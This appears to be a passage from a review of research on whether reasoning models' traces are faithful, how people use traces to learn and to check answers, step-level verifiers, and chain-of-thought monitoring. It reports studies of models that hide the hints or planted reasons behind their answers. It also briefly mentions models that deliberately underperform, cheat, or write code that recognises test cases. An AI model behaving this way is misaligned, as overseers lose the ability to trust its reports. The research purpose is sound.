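The exact percentages are uncertain, because Redwood Research couldn't reproduce the R1 results when it repeated the tests on thirty models in 2026, mostly with an automated research system. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported and looked much more faithful. Part of the difference may come from the model that judged the traces, since Claude 3 Opus rated R1 much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the same text.

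All thirty models still followed some hints, and all were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. Part of that gap arises because a model that sees a correct hint may solve the problem on its second try without using the hint, so it has nothing to acknowledge. When Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the median gap shrank from 34 points to 19. For the newest commercial models, the judge could read only summaries of the reasoning, which can omit mentions of a hint that appear in the full trace.

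### Sentences planted in the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a cause of the model's answer inside the reasoning trace, whereas the hint tests placed one outside it. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for several lists. One was of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and it included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then started the model's reasoning for that list with a sentence saying that it should avoid Einstein, and let the model continue.

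Some of the planted reasons were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The written reasoning clearly affected the answers. Across 50 such questions, the expected item now appeared in only 8% to 26% of lists after an extreme reason and in 7% to 44% after a plausible one, depending on the model.

The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. The models gave the planted reason in 1% to 18% of replies when it was extreme and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. In the other replies they gave different reasons, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention.

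This is evidence about the explanations models give afterwards, and much less about their reasoning traces, which contained the real reason in plain words. Some chat formats remove reasoning between turns, so a model may not have been able to see its earlier reasoning when it answered the second question. The largest Qwen model's 71% would be hard to reach by guessing, so that model, at least, could probably see it.

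### How a trace can shape an answer without explaining it

In the fish example, the hint could have made the model choose fish directly, in which case the argument had no effect on the answer. Or it could have made the model write an argument for fish, which then led it to choose fish. In the second case, the trace affects the answer, and deleting the argument might well change the answer. But the trace still isn't faithful, because it leaves out the hint that made the model argue for fish.

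Editing a trace and checking whether the answer changes can therefore show that the text affects the answer, but not that it contains everything that does. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction but still recommend such tests, because a trace that has no effect on the answer is a worse explanation than one that does. They add that a paraphrased step may be unlike anything the model would write, which could be enough to change the answer.

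They mainly argue that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation of a model's behaviour without further checks. A transformer does many things in parallel and may reach the same result by several routes, while a trace gives a single line of steps. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought had presented it as a way to interpret models. They still consider traces useful for communication and don't want people to stop reading them.

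Barez and colleagues also consider the argument that a trace can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases from its training, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that justification against the patient's symptoms and test results, regardless of how the model reached the diagnosis. They respond that such a justification can lead people to trust the model too much and can hide a bias in how it reached the diagnosis.

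Both points are right, because they concern different risks. The doctor's check can catch a diagnosis that doesn't fit this patient, but it can't reveal that the model tends to overlook a disease in women because its training cases were mostly men. To find that tendency, someone would have to change the patient's sex in the question and see whether the diagnosis changes, much as Anthropic did with its hints.

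An unfaithful trace can still contain useful information. In Anthropic's tests, the models mentioned a quarter or more of the hints they had used, and the company doesn't conclude that reading traces is entirely ineffective. A mention of a leaked answer is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out itself. How much an automatic monitor can gain from such traces depends on the task, especially on whether the model needs to write its steps to succeed.

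## People solving problems with and without the model's reasoning

People may read a model's reasoning to learn the subject well enough to solve the next problem alone, to decide whether to use the model's answer, or to find out how the model reached it. Researchers have tested all three uses, with quite different results. Worked solutions from a model helped people learn mathematics. On logic questions, seeing the reasoning made people trust the model more but didn't help them choose more right answers. When people tried to tell which sentence of a reasoning trace had led to a later one, they did little better than chance.

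### Ten logic questions

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One question asks which of five remarks is most like Voltaire's "Common sense is not so common", and one of the options is a remark that jumbo shrimp may not be very big.

Everyone had a chat window beside the questions and had to consult the model at least once per question before answering. Each person used one of three versions:

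- **Answer only:** GPT-5 gave its answer and nothing else.
- **Summary:** GPT-5's answer came with a short summary of its reasoning.
- **Full trace:** People saw the whole trace of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and could then press a button to see its answer.

The researchers needed a second model because OpenAI shows only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning. They chose ten questions on which the two models did equally well, each getting five right. The table shows the average results.

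| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Fernandes and colleagues preregistered the prediction that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores. The summary made no significant difference to scores, and people who saw the full trace got fewer questions right than either other group. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about 0.2 points and made the AI more enjoyable to use.

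All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, but only because it scored lower. Its estimate was almost the same as the answer-only group's. People were also poor at judging how they had done compared with others in their group. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.10 or less in every group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their confidence in individual answers was slightly more informative, averaging 5 to 7 points higher (out of 100) for right answers than for wrong ones.

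The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b and had to press a button to see the answer, so something other than the trace's length may have lowered its score. Gpt-oss-20b got as many questions right as GPT-5, but its reasoning for wrong answers may have been more persuasive. Fernandes and colleagues think the button should have helped, because people could form their own view before seeing the model's answer. But people could also skip the answer, and someone who misread a long trace might have done so.

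People's written comments afterwards give some idea of how they used the reasoning. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described relying on the model for answers with little checking of their own, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Working out an answer first and then comparing it with the model's was described by 20.8% of the full-trace group and 28.6% of the summary group. Another 10.4% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the model to "dumb it down".

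All three groups did better than the models alone, so many people must have rejected some of the models' wrong answers. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the help was worth having.

### Why trust can rise when scores don't

When people trust a model more, they accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets five right. A person accepts four of the five right answers and rejects two of the five wrong ones, and so gets six questions right. After reading the model's reasoning, the same person accepts all five right answers but rejects only one of the wrong ones. The person still gets six questions right, but now accepts nine of the model's answers instead of seven.

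The reasoning can raise the score only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is little sign that it did so on the logic questions. People who saw a summary or a full trace rated their confidence in the model's answers at about 77 out of 100, even though half of those answers were wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that when an explanation is fluent and easy to read, people take that ease as a sign that they have understood the problem. They cite their finding that people who rated the AI as more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, even when they trusted it equally. Trust had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for these ratings. However, ratings of trust and enjoyment were closely related, and the experiment didn't vary enjoyment separately. People may have enjoyed themselves more because they believed they were doing well.

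People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses four right AI answers and four wrong ones. This even split is useful for detecting misplaced trust, but it is a poor guide to how people would do with a more reliable model. If nine in ten answers were right, trusting the model more would usually raise a person's score.

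In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), seeing the AI's reasoning increased people's trust and made them modestly more accurate when they had the same information as the AI. When they knew something relevant that the AI didn't, the reasoning made them rely too much on the AI and neglect what they knew. This happened even though the researchers told them that the AI lacked key information and had them decide on their own first. Brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects.

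Explanations can sometimes raise accuracy along with confidence, so greater confidence isn't always misplaced. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a very small group of 20 volunteers answered 12 questions on a specialised task, evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher.

### Reasoning that sounds sure of itself

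How sure the reasoning sounds also affects whether people believe it. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check six facts each, using a model's answer and a step-by-step rationale for it. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate mistake. The researchers also ended some rationales with a sentence expressing certainty and others with one expressing doubt, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

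One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model correctly answered no. In the flawed rationale, Miami is in California but is also on the Atlantic, and therefore isn't on the West Coast.

Everyone saw all six combinations of correctness and certainty. Different groups of 22 or 23 people saw the rationale with the answer, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button.

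| | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 4.09 | 5.77 | 94% |
| Flawed rationale | 3.81 | 5.47 | 86% |
| Expressed certainty | 4.14 | 5.96 | 96% |
| Expressed neither | 3.97 | 5.59 | 91% |
| Expressed doubt | 3.75 | 5.31 | 84% |
| Shown with the answer | 3.92 | 5.66 | 89% |
| Shown after a delay | 3.91 | 5.60 | 95% |
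| Shown on request | 4.03 | 5.59 | 88% |

Changing one sentence to express certainty instead of doubt raised acceptance by 12 points, while replacing a flawed rationale with a correct one raised it by 8. The sentence didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound, so people were responding to its tone. Timing had no significant effect on any of the measures, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

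Many participants said they read the rationales to check the model's logic, and some said contradictions made them wary. People accepted answers with flawed rationales less often, which suggests that at least some of them noticed the mistakes. But it doesn't show that they made better decisions. In the Miami example, the answer is right whichever rationale comes with it, so the best response to the flawed one is to accept the answer and distrust the reasoning. Experiments in which people have to find the mistake test more directly how well they check the reasoning.

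### Which sentence led to which

People may also read a trace to find out how the model works. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested one part of this, whether readers can tell which earlier sentence caused a later one. They used traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B correctly solved 15 GSM8K problems.

To find the true cause, the researchers chose a sentence in a trace, deleted one of the earlier sentences, and had the model write the chosen sentence again. The rest of the text before it stayed the same, and the model always picked its most likely token, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence was a cause, and 8 or more meant that it wasn't. The researchers left out ratings in between.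 They repeated this for the other earlier sentences, except the one immediately before the chosen sentence, because the model would probably just write the deleted sentence again.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. They saw the trace up to the chosen sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose removal would change the chosen sentence. They also saw the start of the new sentence as a hint.

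Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best person scored 48%. Neither a science background, experience with AI, nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the people chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model must work out the total distance. At one point it wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that caused this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model instead went on to discuss what it should find first. An earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious but wrong choice for the cause.

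This makes sense because the 60 metres also appear in the problem, so the model can still read the number after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. The remark about breaking the problem down affects what kind of sentence comes next.

The test therefore identifies the sentences that affect what the model writes next, which may not be the ones its solution depends on. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model needs the fact. A deletion can also change the next sentence without affecting the result. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote "Let me calculate 25% of 16" and soon after divided 16 by 4. When the researchers deleted the quoted sentence, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which also gives 4. The most popular choice on this question was correct.

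So someone could follow the mathematics perfectly and still do badly on the test. The low scores are good evidence that people can't easily tell how a model's text affects what it writes next, but weak evidence that they misunderstand its solutions. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing, so whatever clues they used seem to have misled them about Qwen.

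### Learning from worked solutions

People who want to learn a subject need a method they can reuse, and don't need to know what caused each sentence of a model's reasoning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested whether ChatGPT's solutions provide such a method. They randomly assigned adults recruited online to study algebra or statistics with ChatGPT's solutions, with help written by human tutors, or with neither. Everyone answered three test questions, practised on five others and then answered the same three again. The group without worked help could still check whether an answer was right and ask for the correct one, so the experiment mainly tested what the working adds to the answer.

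| Help during practice | People | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked help | 90 | 55.15% | 57.01% | 1.85 |
| Human tutors' help | 86 | 53.46% | 65.09% | 11.62 |
| ChatGPT's solutions | 98 | 43.51% | 60.52% | 17.00 |

The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without worked help. The differences between the human tutor group and each of the other two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT taught better than people.

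The ChatGPT group also started with the lowest scores and had the most room to improve. It finished only 3.5 points above the group without worked help, partly because more of its members studied college algebra, where scores were lowest. Within each subject, the starting scores didn't differ significantly between groups. In statistics, the ChatGPT group finished 14 points ahead of the group without worked help, but in elementary algebra it finished about 2 points behind.

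Pardos and Bhandari gave ChatGPT each problem without asking for its working, but it wrote the working out anyway, as it had for Chen and colleagues. Both the working and the answer were wrong in 32% of the solutions. The researchers checked every solution by hand, so the learners never saw these errors. When the researchers generated ten solutions per problem and took the most common answer, the error rate fell to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra subjects and to 13% in statistics.

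A test that repeats the same questions may partly measure memory. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, avoided this by testing people on new but similar problems, without help. In an experiment with 1,200 people, those who had seen a model's explanations during practice did better than those who had seen only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for people who tried each problem before reading the explanation, but the explanations seemed to help even when people read them first. People who read them also felt they had learned more, and they were right, unlike the people who overestimated themselves on the logic questions.

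In a second experiment, some of the explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who studied these learned less than people who studied correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the right answers. A flawed solution can still show a good method, and a reader who learns the method may not repeat the arithmetic error. Mistakes in the method itself would presumably do more harm.

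Studies in schools suggest the same. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) describes randomised trials with tens of thousands of pupils aged about 11 to 14 using an online mathematics platform. Explanations and feedback from a model helped more than no support, particularly for pupils who knew less, and their effects did not differ reliably from those of teacher-written support. In one trial, pupils who received a model's feedback were 16% more likely to correct their answer and 7% more likely to succeed on the next problem. The second result is better evidence of learning, because a pupil can correct an answer just by following the feedback.

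### Explanations written for the reader

The learners in these experiments read solutions or feedback written for a reader, not the raw trace of a reasoning model. Experienced educators had also helped design the prompts for the school trials. The results are therefore not evidence that people would learn mathematics from thousands of words of a model's attempts and corrections.

An explanation written for the reader probably helps a learner more than the raw trace. A learner has little use for approaches the model tried and dropped, and the people who rated traces for Bhambri and colleagues found the long ones hard work. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that labels and summarises the parts of a trace and presents them as a diagram or a timeline. In a controlled study, people understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either display than with the raw text, and found it easier.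 This result doesn't show whether the displays help people solve the next problem alone.

A model can also choose a method to suit the reader. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's ordinary explanations with ones it wrote when told to act like a human tutor. On one problem, GPT-4 ordinarily gave a correct but obscure formula, but as a tutor it described picking a value for a number the problem left open. For example, if a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, a student can start with $100, get $120 and then $96, and see that the price has dropped by 4%. The tutor explanations seemed to have a small advantage, but the evidence was only suggestive.

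More explanation doesn't always help. In a smaller study with 322 pupils, Worden and Heffernan compared several kinds of feedback on short written answers. Only feedback aimed at the pupils' feelings helped consistently, both on the next problem and later. The other kinds, including short and long feedback, did little good or did harm. The researchers' explanation was that these gave away so much that pupils had too little left to work out.

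Learners can also write the explanations themselves. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. Some explained their reasoning in their own words and received feedback from a model, some chose explanations from a menu, and some did neither. All three groups improved, and their final test scores did not differ significantly. On new problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, the people who had written explanations scored 11.9 points higher for their explanations, but they were not reliably better at choosing the right answer.

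To compare a raw reasoning trace directly with an explanation, researchers would have to take both from the same model, give them to different learners, and later test all the learners without help. They would also need to include some wrong solutions, because a clear explanation of a wrong answer may be harder to doubt than a messy trace.

Someone investigating the model itself needs to see things a good tutor would cut from the solution, such as a remark about a leaked answer.

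## Finding the error in a written solution

A shop takes 15% off an $80 coat and then adds 10% tax. Asked for the final price, a model writes two steps:

1. 15% of $80 is $12, so the sale price is $68.
2. 10% of $80 is $8, so the total is $68 + $8 = $76.

The second step is wrong because the tax applies to the sale price. It should be $6.80, which makes the total $74.80.

Someone who sees only "$76" can check that the amount is sensible, since it falls between the sale price and the full price with tax. They can also solve the problem themselves and get 80 × 0.85 × 1.10 = 74.80, which shows that the answer is wrong but not why. A reader who has the steps can find the mistake, keep the first line and redo the second.

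Checking the steps can fail too. The arithmetic in both lines is correct, so the mistake appears only when someone compares the second line with the problem. If the model had left out the tax and stopped at $68, there would be no wrong line to find. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists a dropped coupon or tax as a typical failure. A verifier can catch such an omission by checking that the solution uses every condition in the problem, but this is hard to automate when the conditions are in ordinary language.

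### Four displays of the same steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how well people find such mistakes. They gave each of 125 students at two American universities ten solutions to GSM8K problems. One was correct, and each of the others contained a different kind of planted mistake, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

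Each student used one of four formats. Plain text showed the whole solution at once. Interactive text showed one highlighted step at a time. Interactive code showed each step as a line of simplified program code. The fourth format, a graph, showed quantities as boxes joined by arrows.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
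| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences among the three could be due to chance, and so could the differences in time.

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on accuracy, more than any group achieved. Finding the wrong step is better evidence, because a student can't do that by always giving the same answer. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time. This is probably a copying error, although their comparisons between pairs of formats differ across the three measures.

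All three interactive formats put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. These shared features probably explain most of the improvement, since the three formats scored similarly, but the experiment didn't test each feature separately. In the coat problem, they would help the reader notice that the solution calculates the tax on the $80 instead of the $68. A graph would show this error as an arrow to the tax from the wrong box.

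### The formats people prefer

Adding structure to the solution itself may not help people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats of GPT-5's solutions on 50 people. For the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted mistake. The table shows five of the formats and leaves out the direct answer, which had hardly any working to search.

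| Format | Found the planted mistake | False alarms on correct solutions | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps did best on both measures, but slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. People most often said mistakes were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems. They were partly right. They found 90.5% of the mistakes in that format, but also saw the most mistakes that weren't there.

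Each format got at most 50 judgments, split between flawed and correct solutions, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may reflect only a few people's answers. Everyone also saw the same problem six times and must have known it well by the end, although the random order kept this from favouring any one format.

The results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose displays kept the steps and made them easier to compare with the problem, whereas the plans and templates that Lim and colleagues tested changed the text. Those changes may simply have given people more to read and more places to suspect an error.

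These solutions had only a few steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred, which looks for mistakes and then shows them in diagrams. The tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses Z3, a program for checking logical formulas, to test whether each step follows from earlier ones.

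Suppose a trace says the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and then calculates 2025 − 1992. ReasonDiag's logic check passes the calculation because it follows from the claim, but a web search can show that the launch was in 1990. The diagram then shows which later steps depend on the wrong date. Interviews with 16 users were favourable, but interviews don't measure how many mistakes people find. ReasonDiag also flags a claim when it finds conflicting sources or no sources, so false alarms are likely.

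### Agreement, tone and missing steps

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used moral questions, where it is much harder for readers to work out the answer themselves than in mathematics. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a description of a situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

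| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Planted errors reduced trust mainly among people who noticed them. Those people rated their trust at 1.99, while people who missed an error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them read less carefully, or noticing an error may have made others disagree. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

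People were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely" or "obvious" (40.5%) than when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors, but the effect was strongest when steps were missing. Trust and agreement barely changed.

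Missing steps are hard to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Some people may also have thought the step too obvious to state. That can be reasonable in a moral argument, but in a calculation, leaving out a step such as the tax makes the answer wrong.

Six models also found fewer of the missing steps (30% to 68%) than of the contradictions (70% to 94%). A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but produced false alarms on half of the sound explanations. This weakness is serious because missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in model-written reasoning with no planted errors.

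### Telling persuasion from information

On the logic questions in the previous section, reasoning raised trust without raising scores. Counting how many right and wrong answers people accept shows whether an explanation informs them or merely persuades them. If it informs them, the gap between the two numbers widens.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* sets out a protocol for this and tests it on five groups of 25 people. The participants had finished high school, and they judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

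| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was as wide as for people who saw arguments for and against an answer. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right from wrong.

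The one-sided argument is more open to the criticism that it simply persuades people, since it led them to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Two-sided arguments led people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when acting on a wrong answer is harmful. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be chance.

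People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to which model had written them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards.

### Training a model to check each step

A program can check many more solutions than people can. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI describe how they trained a model, called a verifier, to judge solutions step by step. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers favoured solutions for labelling that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier, because each contained a mistake that the verifier had missed. They then trained the verifier to predict whether each step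 was correct.

The score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities for its steps. If the verifier gave the first step of the coat solution 0.95 and the second 0.20, the solution would score 0.19. A correct solution with steps at 0.95 and 0.90 would score 0.855. In a method called best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to the same problem and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

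This method kept a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On questions from exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 solutions per question, the step-level verifier scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, but step-level training also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

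The second kind of verifier reads the whole solution, although its training labels depend only on the final answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Verifiers trained on answers became much less accurate, so they had evidently been using the steps.

### Step-level and answer-level training since 2025

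Lee and colleagues trained some verifiers at the level of individual steps and others only on final answers. They made two versions of each, one that gives a score immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first. In mathematics, step-level training was better for the immediate version and slightly worse for the version that reasons. Across 14 subjects, the two immediate verifiers did about equally well, and the best verifier overall was the one that reasoned in writing and was trained only on final answers.

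Long solutions are part of the reason. If a verifier judges each step correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 86% chance of judging every step of a 5-step solution correctly, but only a 22% chance for a 50-step solution.

Step-level verifiers also tend to reject solutions in which the model corrects itself, because they usually learn that everything after the first mistake is wrong. For example, a model might write that the coat costs $76, then "Wait, the tax applies to the sale price", and finish with $74.80.

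The labels also differed, because people had labelled the steps in mathematics and a language model had labelled them in the other subjects. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the mathematics labels, the immediate step-level verifier got much worse. Step-level checking might therefore do better in law or medicine if experts labelled the steps, though that would be expensive.

By 2026, researchers were combining the two kinds of training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for judging final answers correctly, and the verifier also gets better at judging individual steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also uses final answers to train a verifier to score steps. That verifier averaged 55.2% when choosing among solutions to MATH-500 problems, compared with 50.2% for taking the most common answer. Two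 of the five other step-level verifiers in that comparison did worse than taking the most common answer.

Checking the steps in solutions can also improve the model that writes them. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a program rejected about 34% of solutions with right answers, mostly for arithmetic errors and inconsistent values. A model trained on the remaining solutions to GSM8K problems improved from 45.5% to 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with around 47% when only the answers were checked.

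### Where automatic checkers fail

Verifiers that score well on familiar problems don't do as well on harder ones. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of each step in leading models' solutions to very recent, difficult mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best verifier on an older error-finding test, scored 78.3 on that test and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

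Plausible explanations can also mislead automatic checkers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions with images. When a plausible explanation was added, the models rejected fewer wrong answers, but their rejection rate for right answers also fell by 10.7 points. On average, they became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

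Knowing the right answer can bias a verifier as well. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a verifier with access to the correct answer tends to pass flawed steps in solutions that reach it, much as people overlooked flaws in arguments they agreed with. A verifier can also correctly give a bad proof a low score but list faults that the proof doesn't have. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore trains a second verifier to check the first one's criticisms.

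A warning is useful only if it leads to a better answer. Suppose that a second attempt repairs a share R of wrong answers and spoils a share D of right ones. If a proportion p of the flagged answers are really wrong, trying again gains p × R and loses (1 − p) × D. According to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), it is therefore worthwhile only when

p > D/(R + D)

If second attempts correct 30% of wrong answers and spoil 10% of right ones, retrying flagged answers raises accuracy only when more than a quarter of them are wrong. In the paper's tests, better detection did not significantly improve accuracy under any retry rule.

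Correcting the model while it is still writing looks more promising. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checks the mathematics during writing and reports any inconsistency to the model. Of the originally wrong answers in which the program found an inconsistency, 21% to 51% became right. The program would probably miss the mistake about the coat, though, because 10% of $80 really is $8.

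### When a proof or a test can replace the steps

Trained verifiers estimate whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts them with programs that check a step against explicit rules. Lean is one such program, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to read the model's prose to know that the theorem is true.

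Someone still has to read the theorem. If a person or a model mistranslates the coat problem into formal language by applying the tax to the original price, Lean can correctly prove that the total is $76. Formal checking makes the written steps unnecessary for verification only when the formal statement matches what the person intended.

Most mathematical arguments are still written in prose. As a compromise between prose and formal proof, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof into modules that a model checks separately. This makes the checking more orderly, but the model can still be wrong. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used 21 proofs that experts had already judged, models could accept false proofs written in a formal style, especially in unfamiliar areas of mathematics. People still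 have to check the written steps of such proofs.

With software, a person can run the pricing function and see whether it returns 74.80 for the coat, regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. But tests cover only the cases someone included. Taxing the original price and taxing the sale price give the same total when there is no discount, so the faulty function would pass every test on full-price items and fail only when a test included a discounted one.

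Passing even a thorough set of tests doesn't show that code works if the model found the test cases and wrote the code to recognise them. A developer who suspects this has to examine the code and how the model came to write it.

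## Monitoring what models write: OpenAI's tests and GPT-6 Astra

Checking whether an answer is right doesn't establish how the model behaved, because a model can cheat to get a correct answer or make an honest mistake and get a wrong one. If a model scores 60% on an exam about dangerous skills, it may have done its best or deliberately underperformed, and the score alone can't show which.

Developers look for such behaviour with a monitor, usually another language model that reviews what the first one writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. These properties can be bad, such as deception, or harmless, such as reliance on a particular hint. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model. A more capable monitor finds more in the same text,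 but some models write text in which any monitor would find little.

### Three ways to know what the model did

Researchers can score a monitor only if they know what the model really did. OpenAI arranged this in three ways, across 13 evaluations:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and measure whether the model's answers change. The monitor has to detect the influence. Anthropic's experiments with hints worked in much the same way.
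- In process tests, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
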